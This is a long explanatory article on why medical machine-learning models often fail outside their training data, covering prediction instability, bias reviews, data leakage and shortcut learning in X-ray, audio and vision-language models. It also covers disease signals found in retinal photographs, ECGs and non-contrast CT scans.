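Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, fitted each of several kinds of model 100 times and compared the risks that the 100 versions predicted for the same people. They first used simulated data in which three variables affected the outcome and two were noise, and trained each version on a different sample of 500 cases. Logistic regression averaged 73.4% accuracy, and a neural network with two hidden layers averaged 73.0%. But for people with a true risk of 40–50%, the middle 95% of the predictions spanned 26 percentage points with logistic regression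 and 49 points with the neural network. With 5,000 training cases, the ranges shrank to 8 and 15 points.

Fitting a neural network also involves chance, because its internal numbers start at random values and training goes through the cases in random order. When Miller and Blume kept the same 500 cases and changed only the random seed, the neural network's predictions for these people spanned about 14 points. Logistic regression fitted with a standard deterministic method gave the same predictions every time. In this example, changing the seed had less than a third of the effect of drawing new training data, though Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable.

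The simulation favoured logistic regression, because a logistic model had generated the data. Miller and Blume therefore repeated the test on real data from GUSTO-I, a trial in people with heart attacks, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The neural networks were again less stable. Their predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but these patients' predicted risk was usually far above the 7% cut-off in every version. Much of the variation would therefore not have changed a decision, though it would still matter to a doctor who wanted to tell a patient the actual risk.

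Refitting a model many times takes a lot of computation, but it shows how stable the model is, which the AUROC and a calibration plot do not show. If two models are equally accurate, the more stable one is the better choice.

### Reviews of whole fields

During the covid-19 pandemic, research teams around the world built models for the same new disease within months, often from small or hastily assembled datasets. Varoquaux and Cheplygina report that a review by Roberts and colleagues covered 62 studies of machine learning for covid-19 and found none with potential for clinical use. Leakage was one of the problems, and some chest X-ray models had learned to recognise where an image came from instead of the infection. Wynants and colleagues kept a running review of covid-19 prediction models of all kinds and judged most of them to be at high risk of bias. The large ISARIC 4C study showed that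 the disease itself could be predicted.

Recent reviews have found the same faults in research done without the pressure of a pandemic. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies that used voices, handwriting, gait, brain scans and other data to detect Parkinson's disease. The median accuracy was 95.3%. Using an adapted version of PROBAST, a standard set of questions for judging risk of bias, they rated 259 of the studies (98%) at high risk and none at low risk. Only 20 had external validation. Ten of these allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results, and in eight of the ten, accuracy was lower in the external validation.

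The 98% figure is high partly because the adapted rules count the lack of an external test as a source of bias, although a study without one can still be sound within its scope. When Pinto Neto and Pinho ignored that item, 215 studies (81%) were still at high risk. When they also ignored their rule on sample size, which included some cut-offs they set themselves, 119 (45%) were. This last figure is the most cautious estimate of how many studies had other serious faults, although many of the rest described their methods too poorly to judge. The sample also favoured frequently cited papers, so it may not represent the whole field.

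In 46 of the reviewed studies, the researchers reported the number of recordings or images but gave no usable count of people, so readers can't easily check whether one person's recordings appeared in both the training and test data. In 161, they did not explain how patients were diagnosed. According to the review, even specialists diagnose Parkinson's correctly only about 80–84% of the time, so a model that agrees with their labels 95% of the time may be reproducing some of their mistakes.

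*Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 studies for leakage. The studies predicted deaths and complications among people with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In 25 of them (62.5%), the researchers chose predictors or filled in missing values before splitting the data. Seven studies tested their models on a separate group of patients, but only two of these used patients from a different hospital or region. The other five used later patients from the same hospital.

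Several of these studies also show plain overfitting. In a study of 380 patients, one team's model for predicting poor outcomes after surgery had an AUROC of 0.997 on its training data but 0.716 in cross-validation. Another team's model, for predicting long hospital stays, fell from 0.96 to 0.71.

Mao and colleagues calculated an average AUROC of 0.89 across nine studies for predicting death in hospital or within 30 days. They estimated that the AUROC in a new study could be anywhere from 0.67 (a weak model) to 0.97 (an excellent one). Even this range may be too optimistic, because averaging results cannot remove an error that most of the studies share.

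A study with a high risk of bias can't show whether its model works. The model may still work, but someone would have to test it again on new patients to find out.

### Machine learning and logistic regression

Flexible models can fit more complicated patterns than logistic regression, but they can also fit more noise. Whether they are the better choice depends on the data.

*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons at low risk of bias. All used tables of patient data, such as ages, diagnoses and blood results. On average, machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in AUROC. The analysis provided little evidence on other aspects of performance, because 56 of the 71 studies it drew on did not report calibration and only one reported clinical utility.

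One likely reason is that clinical tables already reflect a lot of medical knowledge. Doctors measure creatinine because they know it reflects kidney function, and the risk often rises fairly steadily with the value. A flexible model may have little left to discover, and it needs more data to do so. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forests, which combine many decision trees, could need more than 20 times as many outcome events per predictor as logistic regression. Simple models can also have too little data, as in a 2023 review where 73% of logistic regression models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

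Leakage can also make complicated models appear to outperform simpler ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed political science papers in which machine learning seemed far better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

Defenders of flexible models reply that these models are strongest on data other than tables. Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is clearly better for images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a model has to learn which combinations of thousands of pixels form a tumour or a damaged blood vessel. Nobody can write these combinations down as a short list of risk factors. Very large datasets also help, because they contain enough cases to separate a real interaction between variables from a chance one.

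This reply is convincing, but using images does not guarantee that a neural network will do better. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a comparison in which convolutional neural networks, the standard type for images, were no better than an older method at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The largest datasets in that field have little more than a thousand people, far fewer than the number of images used to develop Google's algorithm for diabetic eye disease. For an ordinary table with a few thousand patients, logistic regression is a sensible starting point, and a more complicated model should have to beat it on calibration and net benefit as well as AUROC. However, the 2019 analysis is old and does not establish how newer methods would compare.

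### Sharing code and data

Outsiders can find many of these errors only if they can see the code. For example, researchers may report using cross-validation without mentioning that they first chose the predictors using the full dataset.

In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) measured how often researchers make such checks possible. They used keyword searches to analyse about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024, and found that 74% relied on private data or did not share code. About 60–70% of the papers at three specialist conferences used public data, compared with 25% of the journal articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed articles linked to code.

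Keyword searches make mistakes, so the team read 30 of the papers. The searches had found public data in 33% of them, but the true share was 50%. For code, both methods gave 23%. The main figures therefore understate how often data are public, but the shortage of code seems real. It may be even worse, because the team counted any link to a code repository without testing whether the code was complete or would run.

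Privacy law often gives hospitals a good reason to withhold patient records, but it rarely prevents researchers from publishing the code that splits the data and fits the model. Papers with both public data and shared code received on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. Better-resourced teams may be more likely to share, so this doesn't prove that sharing attracts citations.

Rerunning the original code on the original data is also a limited test. If the researchers chose their predictors before splitting the data into training and test sets, anyone who repeats the analysis will get the same inflated accuracy. Open code lets a reader find the step that used the test patients too early, move it after the split, and see how much accuracy is left.

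## Models that learn a shortcut instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints the word PORTABLE on each image. Those patients have more pneumonia, so a model can predict pneumonia by finding the word. This can happen without overfitting or leakage, because the pattern isn't an accident of the sample and the word will still be on the images when doctors use the model.

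Training favors any feature that lowers the model's average error, whether or not the disease causes it, so models can learn shortcuts. A shortcut can also be easier to learn than the disease. A word printed on the image looks the same every time, while pneumonia appears as a faint shadow that varies between patients. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital doesn't reveal the problem, because their images come from the same machines and the word predicts pneumonia just as well.

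### Recognising the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at each of the other two. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled them also counted an image as positive when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

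A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. AUROC is the share of pairs of one ill and one well person in which the network gives the ill person the higher score. In the combined data, many pairs had an ill person from Mount Sinai and a well person from the NIH, so the network could order them correctly by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with a pneumonia label and 20% of the others, so a rule that flags every Mount Sinai image has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80%. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which here is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a model that did not use the images.

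Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average.

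In Indiana, the pneumonia model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.815. Models trained on only one source scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, so combining the data had not obviously harmed the model, although all three figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. To isolate the effect of the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five datasets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources. Each dataset had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

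| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on the balanced dataset had the lowest internal score and the highest external score. When pneumonia rates were unequal, the shortcut inflated the internal score and made the model worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

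Using images from a single hospital doesn't solve the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department had portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two sets of images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model could also have used the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers noticed the visible differences between the two sets only when they went back and looked at the images.

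### Covid-19 X-rays from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams got X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any feature that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH.

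The models did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Valencian images also did well on images from that region and poorly on others, even though their positive and negative cases came from the same region. Simpler models showed the same loss. The loss also persisted when the researchers counted a Valencian patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19, so a difference in how positive cases were defined didn't explain it. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) likewise reported high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

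DeGrave and colleagues looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image or the markers showing the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The predicted odds of covid-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a million-fold. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of the same size changed the odds as much.

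Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. If more men than women are infected at both the original and the new hospital, a model that can recognise sex from an X-ray will keep part of its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise sex in images from new hospitals, and concluded that genuine signs of covid-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. This estimate is rough because they did not measure how much each such shortcut contributed.

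### Separating infection from symptoms by matching

By July 2022 researchers had published 93 papers on detecting covid-19 from coughs, speech or breathing, and 44 of them reported a performance score above 0.90. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on recordings of coughs, sharp breaths and a spoken sentence from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had a positive PCR test. When they split the participants randomly into training and test sets, the best model had an AUROC of 0.846.

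The way volunteers were recruited had exaggerated the link between infection and symptoms. Many came through the national testing service, which mostly tested people who already had symptoms. Others came from a survey of randomly chosen people and were more often uninfected. The correlation between having symptoms and having covid-19 was 0.66 among the volunteers, compared with about 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. A model could therefore score well by detecting sounds of illness in general, rather than of covid-19 specifically.

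Matching removes this advantage by choosing test groups with the same symptoms. Suppose 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people record themselves, and a model can detect only whether someone has a cough.

| | Infected, before | Uninfected, before | Infected, matched | Uninfected, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 800 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No cough | 200 | 800 | 200 | 200 |

Before matching, the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80. After matching, half of each group has a cough, so the AUROC is 0.50. Any accuracy above chance after matching must come from another sound or from a difference the researchers didn't match on.

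Coppock and colleagues matched people on recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no health questions, including whether they had a cough, a sore throat or asthma. This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, and the AUROC fell to 0.619. Training on matched data raised it only to 0.635. Some of the remaining performance may reflect unmeasured differences, such as where people made their recordings, but the researchers' checks on this were inconclusive.

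Covid-19 causes coughs, so matching on cough removes some genuine signal along with the bias, and the original model may still have detected some effects of the disease despite the fall. Matching tests whether sound adds anything to what people can report themselves. In a simulated general population, where 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, a model using a symptom questionnaire and basic personal details had an AUROC of 0.757 and the audio model 0.733. Using both gave 0.787. When the team weighed infections prevented against the drawbacks of isolating people, adding audio helped in some settings but not in others, a small benefit for the effort of collecting recordings.

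### Refried beans and recorded race

Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, it achieved moderate accuracy and produced saliency maps for its predictions. Knee X-rays don't show whether someone eats beans, so the network may have used signs of the patients' age, background or clinic that correlated with their diet. The same accuracy and maps could have been mistaken for a discovery if the researchers had chosen a plausible disease instead.

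Medical images contain more personal information than doctors expected. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99, including in tests on data from other hospitals, although radiologists generally assume the task is impossible.

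The researchers tested several explanations. A model given age, sex, diagnoses and body build, but no image, had an AUROC of at most 0.65. The networks did about as well on X-rays with no disease, and still worked when the researchers removed the brightness information that reflects bone density. Restricting the data to one hospital or one type of equipment made little difference. In most cases the networks needed only one ninth of an X-ray. These results rule out explanations based on one measured factor, but don't show what the networks use.

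The information models use to predict race may differ between types of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models given heart ultrasounds predicted age and sex well at other institutions but race poorly, and seemed to infer race from other patient characteristics. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* describes models that predicted race from heart MRI mainly by using areas outside the heart. Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced the models' accuracy almost to chance.

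Deleting race from a dataset doesn't prevent a model from using it if the model can infer race from the remaining data. Suppose doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients, so those who have it are less likely to be labelled as ill. A model trained on these labels may learn to predict lower risks for Black patients. If the same risk cut-off applies to everyone, the model will then miss more of the Black patients who are ill.

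*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients across five datasets, and that these gaps were larger than radiologists' gaps. The model also encoded race, but that doesn't establish that it missed disease because it recognised race. Biased labels or differences in disease severity could produce similar gaps. Developers need to report sensitivity and specificity for each group, whether or not race is an input.

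### Answering without the image

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can also use the question itself as a shortcut. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that four leading models from 2025 kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

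The share of accuracy a model keeps without images exaggerates the problem, because some guesses are correct. On questions with four options, a model that scores 50% with images would keep half its accuracy by guessing. Many questions also include a patient history from which a doctor could make the diagnosis. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) therefore selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed needed the image. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the images and 38% without them, while guessing would score 20%. GPT-5's text-only score fell to 20% when the team replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so the original options had probably provided clues.

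Replacing an X-ray with one for which the correct answer is the opposite is a stricter test than removing it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this test. Even the four systems that did use the image repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the replacement, when those answers were wrong. One medical model answered yes to every question. On 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

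Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine newer commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. None reported a finding when shown a blank image. The researchers then used software to erase the lesion from 219 scans and other medical images, filling the gap with realistic tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. They measured

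$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case to someone else. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) is 0 for a model that ignores the lesion or reacts only to signs of editing, and 1 for a perfect one. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, and still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions.

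Some of those reports may have been right, because specialists still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images they checked. The models reported the finding 43% of the time on the 20 images the specialists accepted as clear. The sample is small and one specialist judged each image, but the result suggests that the models often rely on the surroundings or the question.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, after which it marked only 10% of the erased lesions as present. The training did not improve its performance on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each with one image showing a polyp and one without. A later version, also trained on unedited images, improved on such pairs, including pairs from a hospital whose images it had not trained on.

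### Pathology models that encode the hospital

Pathology laboratories use different stains and scanners, so microscope images also contain clues to which hospital they came from. This matters most for foundation models, large networks that developers train once on many images and then adapt to many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten of them and found that their internal descriptions of images predicted the hospital more accurately than the tissue or cancer type. For all but one model, the accuracy of predicting the hospital was 93–99%, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

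Encoding the hospital causes errors when a model treats two images as similar because they came from the same laboratory, but it isn't an error in itself. In the comparison of ten models, mistakes about cancer type tended to involve images of other cancers from the same hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) measures the problem with an index based on which images a model places close together. A high value means that neighbouring images tend to share a tissue or cancer type more than a hospital.

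*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, which found none fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and statistically correcting the models' outputs did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. Average results can also hide failures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even in models where biology usually outweighs the hospital signature, the signature is stronger for some images.

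### What the checks can show

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Whether accuracy remains when the groups are alike in measured factors | Unmeasured factors; it may also remove real signs of disease |
| Masking | Whether a model can still predict the disease with the relevant organ hidden | Shortcuts inside the organ |
| Editing one feature | Whether that feature changes the prediction | Features nobody thought to edit; traces of the editing |
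| Data from new sites | Whether accuracy holds elsewhere | Shortcuts that exist at every site |
| Saliency maps | Which areas affect the prediction | Whether the model uses a sign of disease there |

In *Mask of Truth*, masking exposed shortcuts in chest X-ray models, but accuracy showed no sign of them in models for glaucoma, an eye disease. A model can also focus on the correct part of the eye but use the wrong feature there, so a convincing saliency map is weak evidence that it has learned the disease. Saliency maps are more useful for suggesting what to test. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, saw that markers in the images were highlighted, then swapped the markers to test their effect.

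Testing a model at new hospitals gives the most direct evidence of whether it will work elsewhere, but such tests can miss a shortcut that comes from common medical practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube instead of the collapse could pass a test at any hospital where most of the patients have already been treated, then miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Testing it separately on patients without tubes would reveal the problem.

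Researchers can also look for shortcuts before they build a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether image sharpness or contrast alone can predict the label. These networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular open collection, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that each hospital should supply images of both infected and uninfected patients. The results from Mount Sinai suggest also using each scanner for both groups, or at least recording which scanner took each image so that researchers can match on it later.

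## Disease signals found in scans, heart tracings and health records

Neural networks can detect details faint enough to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and the same sensitivity can let them find signs of disease that doctors don't see. The best evidence comes from photographs of the retina, electrocardiograms, and CT scans taken without contrast dye. But doctors already know a patient's age, sex, symptoms and blood pressure, so a new model helps only if it improves on predictions made from these. Researchers call this improvement incremental value.

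### Learning from a better test

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and takes a few minutes. An echocardiogram costs more, because a trained operator has to film the heart with ultrasound. It shows the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. Cardiologists can't read the ejection fraction from an ECG, but damaged heart muscle also conducts electricity a little differently, so the ECG may contain traces of the damage. A network can learn to find them if the echocardiogram supplies the label:

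1. The developers find patients who had both tests close together. The ECG is the input $x$ and the ejection fraction from the echocardiogram is the label $y$.
2. The network starts with random internal numbers, or weights, and makes a prediction $f(x; w)$ for one patient, which is no better than a guess.
3. The algorithm compares the prediction with the label and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \, \ell(y, f(x; w))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
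4. It repeats this over all the patients, usually many times, until accuracy on a separate tuning group stops improving.
5. The developers test the network on other patients who had both tests. After that, the network needs only the ECG.

*Application of artificial intelligence to the electrocardiogram* explains why a network can find signs of disease in a heart tracing that a trained reader misses. Clinicians learn to look for a short list of named features, and a change has to be large before it alters one of them. A network can combine many small, related changes.

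The method relies on patients who had both tests, often because a doctor suspected a heart problem. A model that works on these patients may do worse on people without symptoms, who are the people screening is meant for.

### Sex and heart risk in photographs of the retina

The retina is the one place where a camera can photograph blood vessels without surgery. For *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 people. Some were volunteers in UK Biobank, a British study of 500,000 people, and the rest were patients of EyePACS, a US service that screens for diabetic eye disease.

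The networks identified sex with an AUROC of 0.97 in new people from each source. Their age estimates were off by an average of 3.3 years in the UK Biobank test group, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone. Their estimates of systolic blood pressure were off by 11 mmHg, compared with 15 for guessing the average. They could barely estimate haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

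Doctors don't need a photograph to learn a patient's sex, but the result is useful as a demonstration because the label is reliable and eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information. The two groups also differed greatly: one was mostly White and mostly free of diabetes, while the other was mostly Hispanic and diabetic and had been photographed with several kinds of camera. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one dataset, but this was not an external validation, because both sources had also supplied training images.

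The researchers then trained a network to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years, and compared it with SCORE, a European risk calculator.

| Information used | AUROC for a major cardiac event within 5 years |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Systolic blood pressure alone | 0.66 |
| Photograph alone | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
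| The same five, plus the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE | 0.72 |
| SCORE, plus the photograph | 0.72 |

The photograph predicts heart events, but it adds almost nothing to five facts that a nurse can collect in a few minutes, probably because the network was estimating those same facts from the image. Only 105 people in the test group had an event, so the estimates are imprecise and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. UK Biobank's cholesterol results were not yet available, and the photograph might have added even less to a score that included them.

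Poplin and colleagues also produced saliency maps for each prediction. Eye doctors who did not know which prediction each map was for agreed that 98% of the maps for blood pressure highlighted blood vessels and 78% of those for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. These maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately, so they are only indirect evidence of what the main networks used.

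A later model, ORAiCLE, did better against an established score. *Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) reports that it was up to 12% more accurate than a score based on the Framingham equations, which are widely used to estimate heart risk. ORAiCLE used age, sex and ethnicity as well as the photograph. The developers ran the test themselves, and the gain was largest in the people at highest risk, whom doctors are most likely to be treating already. The photograph may be most useful when the other measurements are missing. Poplin and colleagues cite a US heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data needed for a standard ten-year risk score, mostly because their cholesterol was missing.

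### Weak pumping in an electrocardiogram

Between 3% and 6% of people have a weakened left ventricle without symptoms, and treatment helps once it is found. In 2019 Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*. They trained a network on paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 patients to recognise an ejection fraction of 35% or less, and tested it on another 52,870. The AUROC was 0.93, the sensitivity 86.3% and the specificity 85.7%, according to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review.

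Some of the apparent false alarms may have been early warnings. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* reports that among people with a normal echocardiogram, those whose ECG the network flagged later developed a weak ventricle at about four times the rate of those it didn't flag. The network may have detected damage before the pumping weakened. It could also have picked out people with other heart conditions that lead to weakness later, which a doctor would also want to know about.

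Comparable models have also detected the signal in patients at other hospitals. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, combined five external validations of these models, covering 101,875 patients. Sensitivity was 86% and specificity was 79%. The drop in specificity from the Mayo result is hard to interpret because these studies counted milder weakness as disease, with cut-offs of 40% or 50% instead of 35%. One model reached 92% sensitivity but only 65% specificity, mainly because its cut-off for a positive result flagged more people.

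One of the five, *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), tested the Mayo algorithm and found a sensitivity and specificity of 84% each. Several of the researchers work for Anumana, which sells the algorithm, or for the Mayo Clinic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the product. According to *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, its developers trained the current version on about 94,000 Mayo patients, set the cut-off at an ejection fraction of 40%, and validated it on 16,000 patients from four US health systems. In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) judge its accuracy strong but note that its use is limited in practice because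 not every hospital stores ECG signals in a compatible format.

Suppose a clinic uses a model with the meta-analysis's sensitivity and specificity to screen 1,000 people, 30 of whom have a weak ventricle. The model would flag 26 of the 30 and about 204 healthy people, for a PPV of 11%. This may be acceptable because the next step is an ultrasound scan, which is painless and safe. The clinic would find nearly all the cases with 230 scans instead of 1,000.

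Of the three signals, this one probably adds the most to what a doctor already knows, since a doctor could not estimate the ejection fraction from the same ECG. A network can also recognise a patient's sex from an ECG with an AUROC of 0.97, so part of the score may again reflect things the doctor knows, but age and sex alone would be very unlikely to reach 0.93. A stricter comparison would be with the blood tests that doctors already use to look for heart failure. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines randomised trials that test whether the alerts lead to more diagnoses.

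### Pancreatic cancer on CT without contrast dye

Pancreatic cancer usually causes no symptoms until it is too late to operate. Radiologists look for it on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, because without the dye a tumour and the healthy pancreas are almost the same shade of grey. Hospitals also take large numbers of CT scans without dye for other reasons, such as checking the lungs, and many of these show part of the pancreas.

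Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, built a model called PANDA (unrelated to the pathology benchmark PANDA-PLUS-Bench) to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye. They trained it on 3,208 patients from one Shanghai institution. Laboratory examination of removed tissue confirmed each tumour or other lesion, and two years of follow-up confirmed that the remaining patients had no pancreatic disease.

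Training the network also required the location of each tumour. A radiologist outlined the tumours on scans taken with dye, and software then aligned each scan with one taken of the same patient without dye and copied the outline onto it. The network could therefore learn from outlines that radiologists could not have drawn reliably on the scans without dye. PANDA first finds the pancreas, then looks for a lesion, and finally classifies it. The researchers used similar scanning settings for patients with and without disease, so that the network was less likely to use differences in settings as a shortcut.

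Among 5,337 patients from nine other centres in China, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, PANDA identified 90.1% of cases of ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common and deadliest type of pancreatic cancer, with a specificity of 95.7%. On 291 scans from the Shanghai institution, its sensitivity for this cancer was 34 percentage points higher than the average of 33 radiologists reading the same images. That comparison favours the model because radiologists don't normally diagnose pancreatic cancer from scans taken without dye. Its advantage was 13 points over 15 pancreas specialists who could also see the scans taken with dye.

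Chest scans often cut off part of the pancreas, but PANDA still flagged 75% of patients whose cancer lay outside the image, using indirect signs such as a widened pancreatic duct.

About half the patients in the nine-centre test had cancer. For a more realistic test, Cao and colleagues ran PANDA on the past scans of 16,420 consecutive patients, 44 of whom had ductal adenocarcinoma. It found 42 of them and raised 33 false alarms for this cancer, giving a PPV of 56%. The disease was still about 20 times as common in this group as in the general adult population, where about 13 in 100,000 people have it. For general screening, the researchers estimated that an improved version would find 11 cancers and raise 100 false alarms per 100,000 people, a PPV of about 10%. That estimate assumes a specificity of 99.9%, which they reached after excluding false alarms caused by other abnormalities in or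 near the pancreas. At 99.8%, the PPV would be about 5%.

PANDA appears to add much less to doctors' diagnoses than these accuracy figures suggest. A second group of 4,110 patients included 32 more people with ductal adenocarcinoma, making 76 in all. Among those 76, PANDA detected only two cases that doctors had missed at the first visit. It also found three other cancers that doctors had missed, and one of those patients had an operation intended to cure it. Hospitals without pancreas specialists might benefit more.

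### PANDA in everyday use

Doctors at a hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, began using PANDA on new patients in November 2024. According to hospital figures in Wang's early 2026 New York Times article, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, the model had analysed more than 180,000 scans ordered for other reasons and raised about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that about 300 of these needed follow-up and found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them early. Fewer than 2% of all alerts, and about 8% of those followed up, therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. Several of the patients' scans had raised no concern until the model flagged them.

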